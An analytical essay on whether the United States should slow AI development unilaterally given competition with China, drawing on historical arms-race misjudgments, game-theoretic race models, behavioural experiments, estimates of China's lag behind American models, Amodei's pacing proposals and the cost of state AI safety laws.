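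In the same year, the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. German physicists carried on with small reactor experiments but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Americans learned this in November 1944, when a team following the Allied armies into Strasbourg found the papers of a leading German physicist. By then the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left after hearing that the Germans had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

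The second false alarm followed the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American intelligence officials thought the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, with photographs from new spy satellites, analysts reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States already had several dozen. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and later in the decade the Soviet Union built a large missile force too.

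Starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable, because nobody in Washington knew what Germany was doing and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe. Continuing it required a different reason after papers captured at Strasbourg in late 1944 showed that Germany was not close to a bomb. A government that justifies fast AI development by citing the threat from China may likewise find it hard to stop if the threat turns out to be smaller than it thought, since by then companies and armed forces will have plans that depend on that development.

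An error as large as the missile gap is less likely today because anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models, whereas in 1960 nobody outside the Soviet Union could count its missiles. Americans could more easily be wrong about what China's leaders want. In 1942 they saw that Germany had the scientists and uranium for an atomic bomb and assumed that it was also determined to build one. Someone who sees Alibaba's roadmap and China's chip factories could make the same mistake about a race to superintelligence, and AI Plus is some evidence that people already have.

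The fear proved exaggerated in these two cases, but in others it was too weak. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, several years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely, and Western governments were slow to grasp the size of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons program. Past cases therefore don't justify discounting a rival's efforts by any fixed amount.

A mistaken belief in a race can also start a real one. Arbel and Tokson describe how each country takes the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more. Chan thinks something like this has already happened with chips. American export controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term, but they also led Beijing to treat chips as a national emergency, and he expects that effort may eventually leave China with a chip industry that American controls can't affect.

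## When does it pay a state to slow down while its rival does not?

Suppose two governments both want advanced AI, and each would prefer to have it first. Whether one should slow down then depends partly on what the other does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, gives the race argument its most exact form and makes the assumptions it needs easier to see.

### Two kinds of dilemma

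People who call a unilateral slowdown futile often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In it, two countries can each hold back or race. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), listing country A's ranking before country B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back.

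The trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, differs only in that each country likes mutual restraint best and racing ahead of a restrained rival second best.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, a game in which a country races only because it fears that the other will. The game has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria. Either both countries hold back or both race, and neither gains by changing its choice alone. As Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues summarise the argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), racing makes both war between great powers and loss of control more likely, so restraint is in each side's own interest.

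Holding back alone is a country's worst outcome in both tables, so if the rival is certain to race, the race argument is right in either game that the country should race too. The games differ in whether the rival is certain to race. Neither table covers a third possibility, in which the danger is so great that a country should hold back even if its rival races.

### An example with numbers

The next example shows how the size of the danger determines which game the countries are playing. Its structure and 15 per cent risk come from Roussel and colleagues. The other numbers are illustrative and don't come from published estimates.

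Two equally advanced countries compete to build superintelligence first. A country that pauses puts safety ahead of speed, which makes it slower but still leaves it some chance of winning. The example assumes that:

- a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0;
- a catastrophe costs both countries C, so each gets −C;
- if the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and if it paused there is none;
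- two countries that make the same choice each win half the time, but a racer beats a pauser 90 per cent of the time.

Multiplying each result by its probability gives A's expected payoff.

| A | B | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.765 − 0.135C |
| Pauses | Races | 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.15C = 0.1 − 0.135C |
| Races | Races | 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C = 0.425 − 0.15C |

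If B pauses, A does better by pausing too when 0.5 > 0.765 − 0.135C, which means C must be above 0.265 ÷ 0.135, or about 2. If B races, A does better by pausing when 0.1 − 0.135C > 0.425 − 0.15C, which means C must be above 0.325 ÷ 0.015, or about 22.

When a catastrophe is less than about twice as bad as a safe win is good, each country does better to race whatever the other does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is between about 2 and 22 times as bad, they are in a trust dilemma, where each does best to match the other. Above about 22 times, each does better to pause even if the other races.

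The second threshold is so high because pausing alone makes A only slightly safer in this example. B still wins nine times out of ten, so A's pause reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 13.5 per cent, while A's chance of a safe win falls from 42.5 to 10 per cent. If B also pauses, A's pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 13.5 per cent to zero.

In the trust dilemma, a country can have reason to pause without being sure that its rival will. If C is 3, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 67 per cent likely to do so. That threshold falls to 38 per cent if C is 5 and 14 per cent if C is 10, because each side needs less confidence in the other when both have more to fear from a catastrophe.

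These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one number and keeps the rest.

| Change to the example | Racing dominates if C is below | Pausing alone pays if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| The loser keeps half the prize | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Losing is as bad as winning is good (−1) | 4.9 | 44.3 |
| Racing carries a 5 per cent risk | 7.9 | 75.0 |
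| Racing carries a 30 per cent risk | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| A racer beats a pauser 70 per cent of the time | 0.9 | 2.8 |

The last row matters most for real proposals. A short delay probably lowers a country's chance of winning by less than a long pause does, and if the drop is small, the case for slowing alone is much easier to make. But the example also assumes that pausing makes a win perfectly safe, and a milder slowdown, such as six extra weeks of testing, would reduce the danger by less.

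### What neutrality does to the payoffs

In this example, C is the harm that arises no matter who builds the system. If AI were strictly neutral, C would be zero. A would then do better by racing, whatever its rival did. It would get 0.765 instead of 0.5 if the rival paused, and 0.425 instead of 0.1 if the rival raced.

Those figures still include a 15 per cent chance that the winner gets nothing. A perfectly neutral technology would not have that risk either. Without it, a country that races gets 0.9 against a pauser and 0.5 against another racer, and two countries that both race do as well as two that both pause. There is no dilemma left, because the race does no damage and each side only cares about winning it.

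If a government accepts the neutrality thesis, it can therefore conclude, without estimating any danger from the technology, that it should race. Otherwise, it has to put a number on C.

Showing that AI isn't a neutral tool is not enough to justify slowing down, however. If a catastrophe is exactly as bad as a safe win is good, C equals 1 and racing still dominates. Harm from bad owners changes the value of losing. If a rival would use AI to subjugate the loser, losing is worth less than 0, which raises both thresholds. The dispute about what the winner of an AI race would gain is partly about how bad losing would be.

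C is also relative to the gap between winning and losing. Someone who expects the winner to get a somewhat richer economy could easily think human extinction thousands of times worse than losing the race. If they expected the loser to be conquered instead, they might put C much lower while taking loss of control just as seriously.

### A country with a lead

The countries in the example are evenly matched, but the United States has a lead. Suppose A wins 90 per cent of the time when both countries make the same choice, but only 50 per cent of the time when it pauses while B races. Pausing still divides A's odds of winning by nine.

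If B races, A can now expect 0.5 − 0.075C from pausing and 0.765 − 0.15C from racing, so pausing alone is better for A once C is above about 3.5, compared with 22 for two equal countries. A country with a lead gives up less by slowing down, and its slowdown is more useful, because a careful country that is ahead has a good chance of building the system itself.

B's best reply to a pause also depends on C. Racing raises B's chance of winning from 10 to 50 per cent but creates a 7.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, so it is worth it only if C is below about 4.3. If C is between 3.5 and 4.3, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. If C is above 4.3, both pause, without having to trust each other.

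Roussel and colleagues identify four situations. In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, each does best by matching the other. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races. Preemption is most likely when the countries are close, since cutting a few corners may then decide who wins. This supports people who want to get ahead before slowing down, provided they would actually use their lead to slow down.

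Roussel and colleagues' formulas also show that slowing down becomes easier when the result of the race is less predictable. For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race, their low setting for uncertainty gives thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. The setting changes how strongly speed and existing capability determine the winner, and a country should be more willing to slow down if speed matters less than luck. Roussel and colleagues explain the uncertainty as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their equations somebody always wins.

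They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but most of it comes from Western countries and is a poor guide to how China's leaders would estimate C. President Trump's refusal to slow down after the attack on Hugging Face suggests that public concern doesn't necessarily change a government's choice.

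### Can a greater danger fail to slow anyone?

In these examples, a large enough catastrophe always makes pausing worthwhile. By contrast, Tan (2026) concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect when the players deploy their AI.

Tan compares the player who deploys first with the one who follows. The leader pays the cost of deployment and gets the prize if the system is safe. The follower gets little or none of the prize. Both face the same expected harm from a catastrophe, so that harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following.

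Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and a catastrophe does 500 worth of damage to each state. The leader expects 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, and the follower expects −100. Leading is better by 70 despite the expected loss, and the difference stays at 70 if the damage is 5,000. Tan calls the range of prizes for which leading beats following but still brings an expected loss the "suicide region". With these numbers it runs from 12.5, above which leading beats following, to 137.5, above which deployment is worthwhile in itself. A worse catastrophe raises only the upper limit.

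The algebra is correct, but it compares leading now with following now. In both cases somebody deploys a system that is 20 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe. Both players could avoid that risk by waiting, and in Tan's model the chance that a system is safe rises with the time spent on research. The result therefore applies to a player who is convinced that the rival is about to deploy. It doesn't show that two players who could reassure each other would still race.

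Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND use a model to show that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan explains the difference by saying that the players in RAND's model are deciding whether to start a race, while those in his are already in one. If he is right, fear of the technology is more likely to prevent a race early on than in the last months before a breakthrough.

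A government that doesn't launch a nuclear first strike can expect peace to continue as long as its rival is also deterred, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. But not deploying a dangerous AI gives a government no such protection if its rival deploys one.

Tan also considers a player who thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 500, and the player puts its own chance of building a safe system at 80 per cent and its rival's at 60 per cent, then deploying first is worth an extra 500 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 100. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the players most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to hurry.

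This is a good description of how American companies that warn about AI justify building it. If they are more careful, they may be right to go first when the only alternative is a reckless rival. But both sides can believe they are the more careful one, and at least one of them must then be wrong. Each speeds up to protect the world from the other, which leaves both with less time to make their systems safe.

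In Tan's model, sharing the prize weakens the pressure to deploy first. If the follower were sure of half the prize, a state would gain nothing by deploying first and would only bear the downside. But two states would struggle to make such a promise credible, since the winner of a race for decisive power might no longer need to keep it.

### Racing and pacing over time

A government can slow down, see what its rival does, and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model this with two companies that can change their speed at any moment. They say their results might also apply to the United States and China.

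In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. A disaster is possible only if the more advanced company moves ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing means that both companies advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

The result depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, the companies can't sustain pacing, because each would earn more from a race. If it is high, constant racing isn't stable, because a company would gain by slowing down even against a rival that always races. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, and what each company does depends on what it expects of the other. These three ranges match those in the earlier example.

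Two cutoffs separate the ranges. Let α be how much a company's own progress raises its profits, β how much its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Then:

- lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)
- upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The first is lower because when both companies race, each loses part of its gain to the other's progress. A company whose rival will race anyway weighs the danger against its whole gain, so it slows down only if the danger is greater.

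Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, since companies that keep pace with safety then give up less growth. Patience also makes companies more willing to keep pace, because much of the danger in a race comes later. But if safety is already far behind, even companies that would otherwise keep pace may continue racing, since they would give up too much growth waiting for safety to catch up.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a company with a small lead, exactly level with safety, slows down while its rival races to catch up. If the rival then starts pacing, the slowdown has succeeded. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has lost its advantage and has to race as well. The leader's expected payoff from slowing down is 0.3396, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would expect from racing from the start. The example uses one set of assumptions and is not an estimate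 for any real company, but it shows that a slowdown can fail without being a disaster for the country that tried it. The loss is small partly because the leader can resume racing at once.

In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. Few American politicians who support a slowdown propose to let China catch up. A government that insists on keeping its lead is seeking a bargain that is harder to reach than the one in this model.

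Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company's new capabilities become visible only after six months and g is 0.5, the company could race in secret and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival could respond. In the middle range of danger, pacing may therefore last only if the delay is short. Public releases can be a poor guide to a rival's capabilities, as Anthropic's Mythos showed, but outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten the delay.

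An earlier model seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Each team in the model chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a little less caution might win the race, while a team that doesn't know its position has less reason to take that risk.

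The two results are compatible because the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model can't respond to one another later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and this threat deters cheating. Information about a rival's capabilities is therefore most useful to governments that still have time to respond. Near the end of a race, when it is too late to respond, the same information might encourage them to speed up.

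### What one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much safety is lost when one developer slows down and the others don't. It models three American companies as AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human scientists.

In Gan's scenario, companies that race devote half their compute to improving their models and get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would reduce that share of compute to 0.06 per cent, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 per cent. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose some of the other inputs to fit them.

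If only one company adopts the rule, the other two slow down from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a drop about 27 per cent as large as the one the common rule would achieve. One company's restraint therefore helps everyone else, but that company would still do better by speeding up again.

In the earlier example, only the winner's system could cause a catastrophe, and slowing down alone removed only a tenth of the risk. Unilateral restraint does better in Gan's model, partly because every company's AI is dangerous in itself, so a company that slows down reduces its own contribution to the risk whatever the others do. A slowdown by one country therefore helps directly if the main fear is a series of accidents at many developers, but if the main fear is the first superintelligence, it helps only by changing who builds that system or how carefully they build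 it.

Gan also distinguishes two reasons why companies race. A company bears only part of the harm it risks causing, and it hopes to take the prize from its competitors. A company in the race would accept another month's delay only if that month lowered the total hazard by at least 8.3 per cent, while the industry as a whole would accept it for a reduction of 0.25 per cent. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize.

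That result depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25 per cent, removing competition first closes 69 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 91 per cent when the chance is 75 per cent. If Gan removes the other cause first, competition accounts for only 20 and 39 per cent of the gap in these two cases.

More safety work doesn't end the race in this model either. When every company has to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety instead of 5, the risk in a race falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. But the companies respond by putting 75 per cent of their compute into capability research, which offsets part of the gain. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 requires internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan expects it not to change the incentive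 to race.

### How people behave in a race

All these models assume that players calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They analysed decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs, recruited online. Each participant played a company developing a technology.

In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 points but could lose everything in a setback, which was more likely the more often that player had been unsafe. Depending on the group, a winner who had always been unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 per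 cent chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People did not play significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. Their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict how they played.

The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis. When both players in a pair had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34 per cent higher odds of an unsafe choice. The evidence is weak because the p-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and rose to 0.113 when the analysis excluded each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated odds of an unsafe choice fell with each step behind.

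The rival's last move predicted behaviour more reliably. When two players were level, a player who had just chosen safe had about 80 per cent higher odds of choosing unsafe next if the rival had just chosen unsafe. This fits the trust dilemma, in which players do best to match each other, although people may copy a rival for many other reasons.

The experiment is weaker evidence about a shared catastrophe, because a setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied. An unsafe rival could beat a safe player but couldn't destroy what that player had earned. Governments also have advisers, far more at stake than the online participants, and more than the few seconds those participants had to think. The result is best read as a warning that one side's caution may depend on what it has just seen the other side do.

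Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven language models and extended it to as many as five players. They found no strategy common to the models. Even models that chose unsafe development about equally often could respond quite differently to being behind or to a rival's last move.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the game. Some recalled the rules well but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic, or changing the form of the answers but not the rules, could alter their choices. Simulations with language models are therefore poor evidence of how governments would behave, even when the results look plausible.

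### Two players who agree about the danger

Most of these models treat a country as a single player. But American companies race against each other as well as against China, and a president may care more about the next election than about the country's position in ten years. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such contests within a country can lead it to act against its long-term interest.

More competitors usually make a race more dangerous. In Gan's model, the risk is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. But if companies are racing mainly to beat their domestic competitors, they may be moving faster than even a government determined to beat China would choose. A rule that binds all of them could then reduce the danger without weakening the country's position much. The two-country table leaves out this benefit because it assumes that each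 government has already chosen its country's speed.

The models also assume that players know the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely, and admit that the uncertainty is large. Nobody has measured C, or the chance that a racer beats a pauser. The table of thresholds shows that plausible changes to these numbers can turn a case for racing into a case for pausing alone. Anyone who says game theory proves a slowdown irrational is therefore assuming particular values for them, even if those values are unstated.

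Disagreement about the danger can also lead both states to race. Suppose A puts C at 10 and B puts it at 1. B will race whatever A does. Knowing this, A will race too, because it can expect about −1.08 from racing and −1.25 from pausing. If B had also put C at 10, both would have paused.

Now suppose B also puts C at 10, but A believes that B isn't worried. Both may race even though both would have preferred to pause. Good evidence of what the other government believes about loss of control would help each of them. Public warnings are weak evidence, because a government can issue them without believing them. Shared test results and joint research on failures could be more persuasive, because they might change what both sides believe. Even then, each would want a way to verify that the other had slowed down.

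Most of the models also assume that a follower's top speed doesn't depend on the leader's work, though the follower can choose to race when the leader slows. The exception is Gan's case in which companies publish all their findings immediately, so nobody can get ahead and the incentive to race disappears. If Chinese developers rely heavily on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, even if they raced, and the 90 per cent chance that a racer beats a pauser would be too high.

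## What would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed first?

If the United States slowed down, Chinese developers would probably slow down too, at least for a while, because they would have less American work to draw on. A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its developers couldn't draw on American work. The analysis questions the common assumption that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed and eventually overtake the United States.

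ChinaTalk looked at two kinds of slowdown. In one, companies must limit the inputs to new models, such as compute or the use of AI for AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead considerably but not eliminate it. In the other, companies keep building but hold each finished model back for longer, which ChinaTalk expects to preserve the true lead or even widen it. It cautions that nobody knows exactly what a slowdown would look like, and that every version has drawbacks.

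### Less compute

IFP's figures allow a rough check of the first claim. Each halving of the American compute advantage shortens the lead by about 3.25 months, and drafting now recovers 6.5 of the 13 months the full advantage should give. If the advantage shrank, drafting might still recover half of the lead from compute, or it might still recover 6.5 months. The table gives the American lead in both cases, assuming China's compute stays the same.

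| Compute that US companies may use | Advantage over China | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 3.25 months | None |
| An eighth | 2 times | 1.6 months | None |

Giving up half their compute would therefore shorten American companies' lead by between 1.6 and 3.25 months. They would lose the whole lead only if they gave up three-quarters of their compute, and only in the last column. That column is probably too pessimistic when the lead is small, because a follower gains little from copying a leader it has almost caught.

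The conversion from compute to months is uncertain, however. Astral Codex Ten treats a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years, so each halving is worth 3.6 to 7.2 months. At the upper figure, the loss from a single halving could exceed the present lead.

The table is also based on a single cut, after which compute grows equally fast in both countries. Capping American compute at a fixed level would shrink the American lead by another 3.25 months each time China doubled its compute.

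### Later releases

Suppose Chinese developers are 6.5 months behind American companies that release every model as soon as they finish it, and those companies then start holding each model back for six months. If Chinese developers advance only by learning from released models, they stay 6.5 months behind the best public model but fall to 12.5 months behind the best model inside an American company. If their progress doesn't depend on American releases, they stay 6.5 months behind the best internal model and are only two weeks behind the best public one.

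The true lead doesn't shrink in either case, which supports ChinaTalk's conclusion. But the public lead could almost disappear, and some customers might then switch to Chinese models. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

Competitors also learn from a release that something is possible. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, several other companies built their own, according to Epoch AI. If a company keeps a breakthrough private and its employees don't talk about it, competitors learn this later.

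According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers have benefited most from following US work in agentic coding, where they are also closest to the United States. AI research is mostly software work, so a model that codes well by itself can help build its successor. Holding back new US coding models might therefore slow the part of Chinese progress that worries safety researchers most.

### When China would catch up

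In these estimates, losing the benefit of drafting could set Chinese developers back once, by about 6.5 months, but would not reduce their speed after that. They would continue to advance with their own chips and ideas.

The United States could therefore halt AI development for 6.5 to 13 months, or continue at half speed for 13 to 26 months, before China caught up. The lower figure in each range assumes that Chinese developers keep everything they have gained from drafting and continue at full speed. The higher figure assumes that they advance no further than their own compute allows.

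Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. One year is close to the top of this range, and two years is well beyond it. Epoch AI found that the gap has varied between four and 14 months since 2023. A slowdown that began when the gap was only four months would leave much less time before China caught up.

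China would also catch up sooner if its developers need American models less than IFP believes. Qian doubts that China's electricity supply or talent, which people expect to help it pull ahead, would make much difference during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for missing chips. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

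These are good reasons to doubt that China would speed up, but they don't show that it would slow down. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could control the pace of AI on its own, is hopeful but calls its own argument speculation. It calls for measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from the public abilities of American ones, which nobody has yet done.

If American defences against distillation succeed, Chinese progress will depend less on American models, and an American slowdown will do less to hold it back. Better defences and a slowdown both take away the same 6.5 months, so their effects can't be added together. It is unclear how well the defences work. OpenAI says that its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent, but ChinaTalk describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning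 from a question, its answer and a short summary.

Theft could make a release delay harmful. If hackers working for China copied a model's weights on the day an American company began a six-month wait, China would have the model six months before American hospitals and software companies could use it to find their own security flaws. A longer wait would widen that gap. A release delay is therefore much safer for a company that can protect its weights from spies.

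### Saving the lead for later

Someone can accept that China wouldn't overtake the United States immediately and still oppose slowing first. They can argue that the United States can use up its lead only once, so it should save it for when a pause would do the most good. A pause in 2026 would give developers time to study that year's models. If much more dangerous systems arrive in 2028, developers would learn more by pausing then, but that requires the United States to still have a lead.

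Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2028, people may think the same about a slowdown in 2026.

A smaller lead would also increase the temptation for both countries to cut corners. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that temptation is greatest when competitors are close, so a pause meant to make AI safer could leave both sides less careful afterwards.

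The American lead is also useful in negotiations. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend extending it to gain time to manage risks and to strengthen the American position in international talks. If the United States has already slowed down, it has less to offer in return for Chinese restraint, and Beijing has less reason to make concessions.

Some risks of slowing down have nothing to do with China. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours preparing for restraint but warns that a badly run slowdown could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. It also warns that chips and ideas may pile up during a slowdown (an "overhang"), so that progress jumps when development resumes and society has no chance to adapt gradually.

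This is a strong case against a long unilateral pause now, but a weaker one against a short or mild slowdown, which would leave most of the lead intact. If the United States waits to slow down, it also can't be sure of keeping its lead. China could steal a frontier model next year, or American chip sales could shrink the gap. Astral Codex Ten predicts that China will solve its chip shortage in the 2030s, so the United States might have no lead left if it waits that long.

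Anyone who wants to save the lead should also say when they would use it. Fist and colleagues come closest, proposing thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, but they think their version of it will be impossible unless the government prepares now.

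The argument about bargaining is harder to assess. In August, a Chinese account tied to the state broadcaster demanded that Washington first prove that American companies face the same safety rules. If Beijing means this, some American restraint may be needed to start serious talks. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. If China took more risks to catch up, a larger lead could also make the race more dangerous.

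### Amodei's plan

Amodei wants to slow down and keep a large lead at the same time. His September plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
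3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to take without waiting for others. It helps outsiders see whether a company is keeping its promises, but it doesn't require the company to develop AI more slowly.

Amodei accepts a version of the race argument in the second step. In a passage Qian quotes, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead", so he wants to make the lead as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says he supports limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

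The two parts of the plan are compatible in the short term. If stricter controls halved China's compute, they would add about 3.25 months to America's compute-based lead, and American companies could use some of that time for safety work. But Beijing regards the controls as an attempt to keep China behind, so the controls could make the third step harder.

In November Amodei added a limit on AI self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that the wait could get longer. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

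Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car, not just drive a little slower. He supposes that after self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the level he fears. Waiting 14 days for each generation would delay that by only 12 weeks.

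Waits of 90 days would add up to about 18 months, far longer than the American lead. But developers can keep working with the previous model during each wait, so they lose only the extra speed of the new one. A 90-day wait sets them back 30 days if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast.

The rule would therefore set the United States back only a little while people still do most of the research, but much more once AI does it. Amodei most wants to slow down at that later stage, but falling behind an unrestrained rival could also do the most damage then. Whether the United States could safely accept the longer wait would depend on how close China was to the same kind of AI self-improvement.

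### What ordinary safety rules cost

Legislators have mostly considered measures far milder than a halt. Bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the biggest AI companies to publish safety policies, test whether their models could cause mass casualties, and tell the government about serious dangers. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of such bills.

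Alexander began with METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models and together spend about $20 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work, about 0.1 per cent of what he expected a future OpenAI model to cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delays would bring the true figure closer to 1 per cent. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for outside audits and checks on where chips are, which safety campaigners would probably ask for next.

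The 1 to 2 per cent is an increase in the cost of training a model, not a share of the lead over China. It would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. At 3.25 months per halving, the United States would lose about three days.

Decisions about chips matter far more. Alexander cites an IFP projection in which allowing sales of advanced chips to China cuts the American advantage in newly added compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same conversion, that would shorten the American lead by more than seven months. He wonders why some people who call safety rules a gift to China support these sales.

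His estimate doesn't cover every safety rule. A mandatory 90-day wait causes a delay even if it costs little money, and a regulator that can block a model might delay it for much longer. Alexander also considers the case where his estimate is too low by a factof ten and there are ten such rules. Training costs would then roughly double, which is equivalent to halving compute, or losing about three months. That would be a serious setback, though still smaller than the one from the chip sales.

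Some rules might help the United States stay ahead. Better data centre security, for example, makes it harder for Chinese spies to get in as well as for hostile AI to escape. Alexander worries more about laws that burden everyone who uses AI, such as a 2024 Colorado act that would make schools, hospitals and employers assess their systems for discrimination every year. Such laws could slow the adoption of AI, which is where he thinks China is most likely to do better than the United States.

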